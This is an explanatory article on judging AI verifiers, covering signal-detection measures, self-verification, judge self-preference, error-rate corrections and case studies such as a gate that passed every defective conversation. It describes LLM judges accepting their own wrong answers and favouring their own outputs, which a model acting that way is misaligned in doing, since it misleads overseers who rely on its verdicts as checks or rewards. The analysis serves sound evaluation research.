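# Whether an AI Verifier Detects Wrong Answers or Only Agrees with Its Own

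## How a verifier can score well and still miss errors

Large language models check answers as well as write them. Developers use one model to grade another on a benchmark, filter bad examples out of training data, pick the best of several attempts, or supply the reward for training another model. The model that writes an answer is the generator, and the model that judges it is the verifier. The verifier receives the question and the proposed answer, but not the reference answer, and returns a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". When one model does both jobs, researchers call this self-verification.

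A verifier is useful only if its verdicts depend on whether the answer is correct. The usual score for verifiers, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor test of this. Most of a good generator's answers are correct, so a verifier that approves nearly all of them will usually be right.

### Four outcomes and one example

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The false acceptance rate, 1 − TNR, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Many papers call this the false-positive rate.

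Some work counts in the other direction. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), a comparison of systems that check AI agents' work against a list of criteria, treats "unmet" as the positive class, so its false positives are good work that the verifier turned down. The paper also explains why it matters which error a verifier makes. If verdicts serve as rewards, accepting bad work can reinforce it, whereas rejecting good work can slow learning but rewards no failure. (This is an argument; the paper measures neither effect.)

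Suppose that of 4,000 answers, 3,700 are right and 300 are wrong, so the base rate, the share of answers that are correct, is 92.5%. A verifier with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% accepts 3,552 of the right answers and rejects the other 148. It catches 75 of the wrong answers and accepts the other 225. Its accuracy is 90.7% (3,627 correct verdicts out of 4,000), which is lower than the 92.5% a program would get by printing "correct" for every answer without reading it.

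The rates in this example are realistic. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports TPRs above 96% and TNRs below 25% for language models judging feedback on students' programs.

The trouble comes from how accuracy weighs the two rates:

accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × TNR

When 92.5% of the answers are right, the TPR counts about twelve times as much as the TNR towards accuracy. Accepting every answer would be more accurate than using this verifier whenever more than about 86% of the answers are right. With the same TPR and TNR, the verifier would have an accuracy of 60.5% on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

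Other common scores do little better. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 94.0% in the example, but 92.5% of all the answers were right, so checking them raised the share by only 1.5 points. The F1 score, which combines precision with the TPR, ignores true negatives. It is 95.0% for the example verifier and 96.1% for the program that accepts everything.

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

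The simplest fix is to give right and wrong answers equal weight, however many there are of each. Balanced accuracy does this by averaging TPR and TNR. Youden's J, which comes from the evaluation of medical tests, is TPR + TNR − 1. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two measures carry the same information. The example verifier has a balanced accuracy of 60.5% and a J of 0.21. A verifier that accepts everything, or follows any other policy that ignores the answer, scores 50% and 0.

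Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a reason to prefer J that goes beyond fairness between the two classes. Suppose a verifier's job is to estimate how often a generator is right. The share of answers it accepts will be

share accepted = x × TPR + (1 − x) × (1 − TNR)

where x is the true share of right answers. If two generators differ in x by some amount, their measured scores differ by that amount multiplied by J. Put the example verifier to work on a generator that is right 92.5% of the time and another that is right 82.5% of the time, and it will report 94.4% and 92.3%. A gap of ten points has shrunk to 2.1, which sampling noise could easily swallow.

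Collot and colleagues also describe a real choice between two judges, tested on 1,000 responses of which 83 broke a safety rule. One judge caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the other caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge had higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). In 100,000 simulated contests, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that best ranked a group of models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Those exact margins, unlike the algebra, probably would not carry over to language-model verifiers, because the simulation drew each judge's TPR and TNR at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, whereas real verifiers tend to have a high TPR and a low TNR.

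### Discrimination and threshold

Balanced accuracy still combines a model's ability to tell two kinds of case apart with its bias toward one answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a related problem, testing whether a model can identify requests that need an outside tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. They distinguished the two kinds of request about equally well, but Gemma needed to call the tool more often and Phi less often.

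Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two components. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains it for airport screening. A screener who looks at a bag gets some amount of evidence that it contains a forbidden object. Bags that contain one produce more evidence on average, but the amounts for bags with and without one overlap, so no threshold sorts the bags perfectly. The screener picks a threshold and stops every bag above it. For a verifier, the evidence is whatever in the model's processing bears on whether the answer is right, and the verifier accepts every answer above its threshold.

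How far apart the two distributions lie is discrimination, and the standard measure of it is d′ ("d-prime"). Where the threshold lies is the criterion, c. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, a single pair of rates is enough to calculate both:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the example verifier, z(0.96) is 1.75 and z(0.75) is 0.67, which makes d′ about 1.08 and c about −1.21. The average right answer therefore produces evidence about one standard deviation above the average wrong answer, a modest but real separation. But the threshold is 1.21 standard deviations below the midpoint between them, so even the average wrong answer clears it by 0.67 standard deviations. A negative c means that the verifier leans towards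 "correct". Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34 for a model that checked its own trivia answers.

If the example verifier moved to a neutral threshold (c = 0), its TPR and TNR would both be about 70%, without any improvement in its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted (of 3,700) | Wrong answers rejected (of 300) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J |
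|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example (TPR 96%, TNR 25%) | 3,552 | 75 | 90.7% | 60.5% | 0.21 |
| Same d′, neutral threshold | about 2,607 | about 211 | 70.5% | 70.5% | 0.41 |
| Accepts everything | 3,700 | 0 | 92.5% | 50% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 300 | 7.5% | 50% | 0 |

The neutral threshold nearly triples the number of errors caught, but it also raises the number of rejected right answers from 148 to about 1,093. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does. J almost doubles even though the verifier is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because J and balanced accuracy depend on the threshold, though not on the base rate.

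A verifier needs a decent TNR to catch wrong answers, but a decent TNR proves very little on its own. Rejecting every answer gives a TNR of 100%. Rejecting 70% of answers at random gives a TNR of 70%, a TPR of 30% and a J of zero. Some real verifiers also reject everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. In one batch of 222 such programs, between 68 and 75, depending on the condition, rejected every test case for their task, good and bad. These programs accounted for more than 93% of all false rejections.

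Thresholds can also shift unintentionally. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, a verifier called Gandalf made about 78 fewer false acceptances and about 44 more false rejections per pass through the test set when it used GPT-5.4 as its model. This pattern suggests a stricter threshold, but the two differences alone do not show whether discrimination also improved. Dong and colleagues shifted the threshold deliberately by adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations, then training the original model to imitate the altered one. Across four models, readiness to act shifted with no significant change in sensitivity.

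### The ROC curve and its area

A verifier that gives a graded score, such as a probability that the answer is right, can be tested at every acceptance threshold. Plotting the TPR against the false acceptance rate as the threshold loosens gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the corner where the verifier accepts nothing to the corner where it accepts everything. If the scores carry no information, the curve follows the diagonal between those corners. J is the height of the curve above that diagonal at the chosen threshold.

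The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example verifier's AUROC is about 0.78, assuming equal variances. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so two models with the same AUROC can operate at very different points on the curve (Cacioli, 2026, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*). A verifier with an excellent AUROC may still accept most wrong answers if its threshold is low enough.

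Cacioli's experiments also give reason for caution about a d′ calculated from one pair of rates. He treated three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as observers and used the log-probabilities they gave their own trivia answers as the evidence. The equal-variance model predicts that an ROC curve with both axes on the z scale is a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and as low as 0.52, because the log-probabilities of correct answers were more spread out than those of wrong ones. If the example verifier had a slope of 0.6, its TPR and TNR would be equal at about 80% instead of 70%. Log-probabilities are a different kind of evidence from a verifier's verdicts, so the slopes may not transfer. But the neutral-threshold figure still depends on the equal-variance assumption, and it can't replace collecting verdicts at several thresholds.

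A smaller problem is that d′ and c can't be calculated for a verifier that accepts every answer, because z of 100% is infinite. The common correction adds half a case to the number of acceptances in each class and one case to each class total. With 3,700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, this correction gives such a verifier a d′ of about 0.7 solely because the classes differ in size.

Dong and colleagues note that on a benchmark with plain yes-or-no labels, the criterion c depends on the mix of examples, so its values can't be compared across benchmarks. It also reflects any bias towards a particular word. When they reversed their question so that "No" meant "act", they found that the apparent reluctance to act in four of the 16 models they tested was mostly a tendency to answer "No". A verifier's bias towards "correct" could in principle also be mostly a bias towards the word itself.

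### Why a model might accept its own wrong answer

This arithmetic assumes that a verifier's TPR and TNR are fixed. Collot and colleagues state this assumption and warn that it fails if a judge treats some models' outputs differently. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) avoids it by computing the rates separately for each pair of answering model and verifier. The assumption looks most doubtful when a model verifies its own answers.

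Suppose a model accepts 75% of its own wrong answers. It may have a general agreement bias, with a threshold so low that it would accept 75% of anyone's wrong answers. It may lack the same knowledge when verifying as when generating, so that whatever led it to make the mistake also leads it to accept it. Or it may favour answers because they are its own, which it could pick up from a label or from the style of the text. These explanations predict different results when the wrong answers come from another source.

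| Explanation | Other models' wrong answers, of equal plausibility | The same wrong answer, in another model's words | The same text, under another author's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agreement bias | Same acceptance | Same acceptance | Same acceptance |
| Shared ignorance | Lower, where the mistakes differ from the verifier's own | Same acceptance | Same acceptance |
| Favour towards own authorship | Lower | Lower, if style is the cue | Lower, if the label is the cue |

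A high false acceptance rate on a model's own answers therefore doesn't establish an own-error effect, meaning that the verifier accepts its own mistakes more often than its general agreement bias would explain. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, makes this point before testing for the effect. Comparing false acceptance rates for a model's own errors and other models' errors can establish the effect, but not its cause. The model may lack the knowledge to recognise its own errors, or it may favour answers it wrote, and either would make the rate lower for other models' errors.

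A verifier can show a large own-error effect without favouring its own answers, because it may lack the same knowledge when checking an answer as it did when writing it. For example, a verifier might solve the question again and accept any answer that matches its own. If it solves questions consistently, it accepts everything it wrote, so its TPR on its own answers is 100% and its TNR is zero. It accepts another model's wrong answer only when both models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, graded models this way, using one model's answers as the answer key, and found that this inflates the scores of models less accurate than the one supplying the key.

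Different models often make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. On another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even across companies and architectures.

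Using another company's model as the verifier may not help when both models lack the same knowledge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that errors are about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

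A verifier's score also depends on which wrong answers the test uses. Cacioli found that his models generally gave their own wrong answers at least as much probability as the reference answers, but clearly separated the reference answers from random wrong ones. A test that uses random errors will therefore make a verifier look much better than it is at detecting the errors it would make itself.

A judge's tendency to favour an answer because it wrote it is the hardest bias to isolate. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) shows that much of strong models' preference for their own answers is justified because those answers are better. The preference is harmful when the judge's own answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) studied those cases in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, where judges chose between two responses. On questions where the judge's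 own response was the worse one, they measured the probability that it voted for that response. They then replaced it with an equally unsuccessful response from another model and measured the probability that the judge voted for the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

Over 37,448 comparisons, an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods disappeared. On a set of mathematics problems, self-preference fell from 30.6% to −5.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 54.1% to 20.0% for Qwen2.5-72B, though the Qwen result rests on only 20 wrong answers. Some self-preference therefore remains for some models. The overall result held when Roytburg and colleagues restricted the replacements to responses with the same wrong answer as the judge's, which is evidence against the explanation that the remaining self-preference comes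 from the judge believing a particular mistake.

Self-preference may still have more to do with how familiar a text is than with who wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges favour text with low perplexity (text that is predictable to the model), whether or not they wrote it. The 89.6% also does not directly apply to verifiers that accept or reject one answer at a time. When an unsure judge must choose between two responses, it picks its own about half the time by chance, which gives the control a lot of apparent self-preference to remove.

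## Judges of feedback on student programs

The rates in the worked example come from a real task. Jain and colleagues took 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students for 69 assignments. They asked 14 language models to repair each program with as few changes as possible and to write comments for the student on particular lines. Each model then labelled the comments from all 14 models, including its own, as "valid" or "invalid".

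Tests show whether a repaired program works, but not whether a comment about it is true. Human experts therefore labelled all 5,973 comments from six of the models. Five of the six sets took them about 200 hours. They used a generous standard, counting a comment as valid if it identified a mistake, suggested tidier code or merely explained what a line did. Even so, 453 comments (7.6%) were invalid; 362 gave incorrect advice and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program. The share of valid comments ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus.

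The judges saw the assignment, the student's program, its test results and the repaired program, and were instructed to list the student's mistakes and analyse each comment before labelling it. Two features of the prompt may each have encouraged them to accept comments. It presented the comments as a teaching assistant's work, though with a warning that some might be invalid, and the comment in its worked example is valid.

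Most of the judges had a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%. The models date from 2023 (GPT-4) to 2025 (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), so newer judges may do better. A high rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' responses, did not guarantee a good TNR.

These rates pool the comments from all six labelled generators. For the six judges that also wrote some of those comments, the rates mix verdicts on their own work with verdicts on other models' work. The rates are evidence that judges tend to accept comments in general, but they can't show whether a judge accepts its own errors more often than other models' errors.

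### A stricter judge or a better one?

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest TNR of the 14 judges, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest TPR. Those rates give an accuracy of 81.5% on the labelled comments. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would reach 90.6%, and one that accepted every comment would reach 92.4%.

Accuracy therefore puts Gemini last, even though it would catch about 242 of the 453 invalid comments and the 96%-and-25% judge only 113. Youden's J puts Gemini well ahead, at 0.37 to 0.21. Neither score shows whether Gemini was better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. For that, its d′ is

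d′ = z(0.838) − z(0.465) = 0.986 + 0.088 ≈ 1.07

The other judge's d′ is 1.08. The two judges differ in their criterion c, which is −0.45 for Gemini and −1.21 for the other judge. If the other judge raised its threshold until it accepted only 83.8% of the valid comments, it would reject 53.6% of the invalid ones, almost exactly the share that Gemini rejected. Gemini was stricter, but this evidence does not clearly show that it was better at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

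The comparison is rough because 96% and 25% are limits that describe most of the judges, not measurements of one judge. A judge at 97% and 15% would have a d′ of about 0.84, well below Gemini's, while one at 98% and 20% would have a d′ of about 1.21. The result also depends on the equal-variance assumption. If the ROC curve had a slope of 0.6 on the z scale, the judge at 96% and 25% would reject about 73% of the invalid comments at Gemini's TPR, and Gemini would be the worse of the two at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

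### Fourteen judges voting

A common remedy for one judge's errors is to have several judges vote. Jain and colleagues first tried a simple majority, in which a comment passed if at least eight of the 14 judges called it valid. The majority vote had a TNR of 19.2%, far below that of Gemini alone.

A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the judges make. If 14 independent judges each rejected 25% of invalid comments, at least seven would reject a given invalid comment only about 4% of the time.

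The alternative was a veto that rejected a comment if at least four of its 14 labels were "invalid". This raised the TNR to 30.9%, with a TPR of 95.5%. On the labelled comments, the veto would correctly reject about 140 of the 453 invalid ones but also reject about 248 valid ones, so nearly two-thirds of its rejections would be mistakes.

| Judge or rule | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Youden's J | d′ |
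|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge at the typical limits | 96% | 25% | 90.6% | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 0.37 | 1.07 |
| Four-vote veto of 14 judges | 95.5% | 30.9% | 90.6% | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.4% | 0 | undefined |

Combining 14 judges helped very little because they tended to miss the same invalid comments. If they had made their errors independently, each with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, the veto would have had a TNR of about 48% and a TPR above 99%. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid comments according to the paper's text, or 29% according to a chart caption, whereas independent judges would all miss the same invalid comment less than 2% of the time. Even rejecting a comment on a single "invalid" label would have let through more than a quarter of the invalid ones. The TPR of that rule could hardly have exceeded Gemini's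 83.8%, because it would also have rejected every valid comment that Gemini rejected.

Jain and colleagues compared the voting rules mainly by how closely the share of comments each rule accepted matched the true share of valid comments. On the generator where each did worst, the worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points, the majority vote by 4.8 and the veto by 2.8. At first, 9.7% of verdicts were unusable, mostly because of formatting faults, and the majority vote was off by 14.8 points. Its error fell to 4.8 points after repairs cut the unusable share to 3.5%.

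A rule can do well on this measure while getting many comments wrong. The veto would wrongly accept about 313 comments and wrongly reject about 248, but its overall estimate would be only 1.1 points too high because these mistakes mostly cancel.

The 17.6-point error came from a judge that was too strict. It put Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2% when the true share was 92.8%. A judge that accepted everything would have been off by only 7.2 points on the same generator.

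### Correcting the acceptance rate

A judge that misses most errors can still help to estimate how often a generator is right, as long as someone has measured the judge's TPR and TNR. Let g be the generator's true share of valid comments and p the share that the judge accepts. The earlier formula for the share accepted then reads p = TPR × g + (1 − TNR) × (1 − g), which simplifies to p = (1 − TNR) + J × g. Solving for g gives

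g = (p + TNR − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. If a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% accepts 94% of a new generator's comments, then g = 0.19 / 0.21, or 90.5%, so the judge's raw figure is 3.5 points too high.

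Raw figures can also be too low. Lee and colleagues show that a judge overrates generators whose true share is below (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR) and underrates those above it. This crossing point is 94.9% for the judge in this example and 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With its TPR and TNR, Gemini would underrate all six labelled generators, even though it accepts nearly half of their invalid comments. The four-vote veto's crossing point is 93.9%, which happens to be within 1.5 points of the true share for five of the six generators, and this explains much of the veto's apparent accuracy.

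The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies errors. With a J of 0.21, an error of one point in p becomes an error of nearly five points in g. Errors in the TNR also matter, more so when the generator makes many mistakes. The next table shows the corrected estimate when the true TNR is 25% but the value used in the correction may be off by five points.

| Share of comments accepted | Estimate with TNR taken as 20% | With the true TNR, 25% | With TNR taken as 30% |
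|---|---|---|---|
| 94.0% | 87.5% | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| 87.6% | 47.5% | 60.0% | 67.7% |

For a judge with a TPR and a TNR of 95% (J = 0.90), underestimating the TNR by five points would change the 90.5% estimate by only 0.6 points.

When a generator is good, most of its comments are valid, so the TPR matters even more than the TNR. The 90.5% figure assumes a TPR of 96%. It would be 95.0% with a TPR of 95%, and 86.4% with a TPR of 97%.

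### How many invalid comments a TNR needs

A judge's TNR is measured only on invalid comments, and good generators produce few of them. If a judge rejects 25% of the 453 invalid comments in the programming study, the 95% confidence interval for its TNR runs from 21% to 29%. Claude 3 Opus wrote only 40 invalid comments, and a TNR of 25% measured on those alone would have an interval from 14% to 40%.

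In the example above, the corrected estimate ranges from 88% to 92% with the interval from 453 comments, and from 80% to 94% with the interval from 40. The true uncertainty is larger because the comments are not independent. Several can concern the same program, and every generator worked on the same 366 programs.

Lee and colleagues also account for the other sources of sampling error. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

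[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + g² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of unlabelled comments that the judge assesses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of invalid and valid comments that people have labelled. Suppose the judge assesses 1,000 comments from a new generator, and its rates come from Claude 3 Opus's 40 invalid and 833 valid comments. The margin of error is then about 11 points either way. With all 5,973 labelled comments, it is still about 7.6 points.

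If people instead labelled 873 of the new generator's own comments, the margin would be about 1.9 points without a judge. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone, given the same number of labels and unlimited judge verdicts. If the TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above roughly 85%, and even then the advantage may hold only when g is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

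The correction is therefore attractive mainly because a team could measure a weak judge's rates once and apply them to every later generator, without paying for new labels each time.

### When the rates change with the generator

Reusing a judge's TPR and TNR requires them to stay the same across generators. Jain and colleagues assume this in a regression that jointly estimates the share of valid comments from each of 14 generators and the TPR and TNR of each of 14 judges. The regression is fitted to how often each judge accepted each generator's comments, with a penalty for departing from the human labels.

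Without human labels, the regression was off by as much as 15.8 points. When it had labels for five generators, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The paper calls this a twofold improvement on the veto, but the numbers aren't comparable because 1.2 is an average over generators held out one at a time, while 2.8 is the veto's worst error among six generators.

A simple baseline that uses no judge, predicting that each generator would match the average of the other five, gives an average error of 2.3 points. The judges did add information, but the generators were so similar that this baseline left little room for improvement.

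The results also suggest that the veto's TPR and TNR varied between generators. If its average TPR of 95.5% and TNR of 30.9% had held for GPT-4's comments, it would have accepted 91.9% of them, 5.4 points above the true share. But its largest error on any generator was 2.8 points, so it must have rejected more of GPT-4's comments than those averages imply. One possible reason is that about a third of GPT-4's invalid comments (40 of 123) referred to code that did not exist, compared with 15% for the other five generators, and such comments should be easier to catch.

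According to Lee and colleagues, the correction assumes that the judge is as likely to give each verdict on a right answer in the new set as in the labelled set, and likewise for wrong answers. If this holds, the correction works even when the model that generated the new answers is much better or worse than the one that generated the labelled answers. They warn that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break the assumption.

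*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and judges saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter. Fiedler measured the judges' rates on Qwen's answers and used those rates to correct both models' scores.

In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The judge Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The correction made this estimate much worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

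Fiedler derives the size of the error. If the rates come from an old generator and g is the new generator's true share of right answers, then

bias = [g × (TPR_new − TPR_old) − (1 − g) × (TNR_new − TNR_old)] / J_old

For Gemma in biology, the formula gives [0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047)] / 0.383, or about −46 points. The correction put Gemma's accuracy at 24.4% when it was 76.6%, so the formula accounts for most of the 52-point error. Nearly all of that error came from the difference in TPR. In engineering, the TNR also differed clearly, at 63.7% for Gemma and 79.6% for Qwen.

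Fiedler recommends comparing J across generators before reusing a judge's rates, but this check can miss a damaging difference. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied (Gemma led by 0.3 points), and the interval for the difference in Mistral Large's J included zero. The correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Comparing only the TPRs would have detected a difference, because they were 88.7% and 94.7% and the interval for that difference excluded zero. The difference is harder to detect in J because J also includes the TNR, whose sampling error is larger when there are few wrong answers.

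Measuring the rates separately for each generator removes the bias, but the calculation still divides by J. When Fiedler did this in biology, the estimated difference between the models was −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to +53.

PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, avoids that instability. It starts with the share of right answers among human-labelled answers from the new generator, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers. The fraction shrinks towards zero as J does, so a poor judge adds little information instead of magnifying the errors.

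*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the Rogan-Gladen method with PPI++. In simulations with true positive and true negative rates of 60%, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. On real data, where judges predicted which of two responses people preferred, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, out of a possible 100, compared with 27 to 30 for PPI++.

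However, PPI++ needs human labels for each new generator. Fiedler shows that if a team reuses labels from an old generator, an unbiased version of PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction again. PPI++ was also not fully reliable with a judge as poor as the one in biology. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

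*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge's rates in the calculation but limits them to ranges estimated from the labelled answers, so a shortage of labels cannot push them to implausible values. This adds some bias but reduces variance. The reported mean squared errors are up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower than with the strongest baseline when the rates can also vary with the judge's confidence. This method also uses labels from the generator under evaluation, so it doesn't make reuse safe.

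### A judge that reports no failures

All these corrections work only if the judge's verdicts vary. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed conversational agent that takes food and drink orders, tested for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate that passes or fails each conversation reported no failures in 100 test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

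If a judge accepts everything, its TPR is 100%, its TNR is 0% and p is 100%. The correction becomes

g = (1 + 0 − 1) / (1 + 0 − 1) = 0/0

The verdicts fit every value of g equally well, from no conversations being sound to all of them being sound, so any information about the true share has to come from people.

The gate's TNR might not be exactly zero. The gate detected none of 23 defects, which is compatible with a detection rate of up to about 14%. That rate is only a rough substitute for a TNR, because it is measured on defects rather than conversations. Using 14% in the formula does not help, because the formula then estimates that 100% of conversations were sound, which the reviewers had already disproved.

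The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also scored the conversations for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. The gate did not use those scores, so lenient scoring by the model was not the cause. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate reported 121 failures, and in all of them the agent had returned no response.

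The model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the customer's cart or with the step where the customer confirms the order. The scoring form had no category for such problems, and 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". None caused the gate to fail a conversation.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model routinely detects these defects and that the system then loses the information. The notes make this plausible, but the model wrote them for 57% of the conversations, and a model that wrote them at random would also flag many real defects. To distinguish detection from chance, someone would have to label each conversation as sound or defective and check whether the notes were more common in the defective ones.

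## A model checking its own trivia answers

Most verdicts in the programming study were on comments written by other models. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a model that checks only its own work. In April 2026 they reported how Gemma 3 27B, an openly released Google model, handled 7,227 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with short factual answers.

Gemma first gave a short answer without any reasoning and chose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A separate prompt repeated the question, included Gemma's answer labeled "Your answer", and asked for a "Y" or "N" on whether it was correct. A third prompt asked what Gemma now believed the correct answer to be. GPT-4o compared Gemma's answers with the reference answers and marked 75.5% of the first attempts correct.

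Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, with a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34. (The 68% comes from a chart caption. Elsewhere the paper reports that Gemma detected 30.8% of its errors, which makes the false acceptance rate 69%.) It flagged 540 of 1,764 wrong answers. About 82% of its verdicts were right, only six percentage points more than if it had replied "Y" every time.

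Scoring mistakes can distort this result, because when the scorer marks a right answer wrong and the verifier accepts it, that counts as a false acceptance. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) found that his automated scorer had marked wrong 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed on answers in full sentences. Fixing this overturned one of his main findings. The risk is smaller here, because Gemma's answers were a few words long and GPT-4o agreed with simple text matching on 93% of them. Even if a tenth of the answers marked wrong were really right, Gemma's TNR on the rest would be about 34% instead of 31%.

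Kumaran and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, on 3,500 questions. Qwen answered 58.5% of them correctly, confirmed 95.0% of its right answers and rejected 49.6% of its wrong ones. Its d′ was 1.63, almost the same as Gemma's, so it was about as good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It rejected a much larger share of its errors than Gemma did because its threshold for confirming an answer was stricter (c = −0.83). Under the equal-variance model, Gemma would reject about 51% of its errors with a threshold strict enough to confirm only 95% of its right answers.

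### Wrong answers that Gemma had not given

A second test used 1,929 of the questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers, or foils. The plausible foil was close in meaning to the right answer and of the same kind, the easy foil was on a related topic but clearly wrong, and the unrelated foil came from a different domain. Gemma judged all three foils and its own original answer. The prompt now called each one "The candidate's answer" instead of "Your answer".

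Gemma's d′ was 2.57 with plausible foils and 5.08 with unrelated ones. Its c was −0.78 and −0.14, so the bias towards "Y" seemed to shrink and then almost vanish. To see how its verdicts changed, d′ and c have to be turned back into rates. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), which applies signal detection to human recognition memory, gives the formulas:

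TPR = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false acceptance rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ reverses z, turning a number of standard deviations into a proportion. For Gemma's own answers in the full run, the formulas give a TPR of Φ(2.175), or 98.5%, and a false acceptance rate of Φ(0.505), or 69.3%. For plausible foils, they give a TPR of Φ(2.065), or 98.1%, and a false acceptance rate of Φ(−0.505), or 30.7%. The TNR is more than twice as high for the foils (69%, compared with 31%), while the TPR is almost the same.

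The jump from 31% to 69% overstates the difference, because the two figures come from different sets of questions. On the 1,929 questions in the foil test, Gemma rejected 41% of its own errors, ten points more than in the full run. The increase may come from the different questions or from the prompt, which no longer called the answer Gemma's own, but this comparison can't separate the two.

### Whether the threshold moved

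Kumaran and colleagues interpret the change in c in two ways. In a chart caption, they describe the bias as specific to answers Gemma generated itself. In the text, they attribute it to the difficulty of the evaluation "rather than a fixed tendency toward endorsement". But c could change this way even if Gemma's threshold stayed the same.

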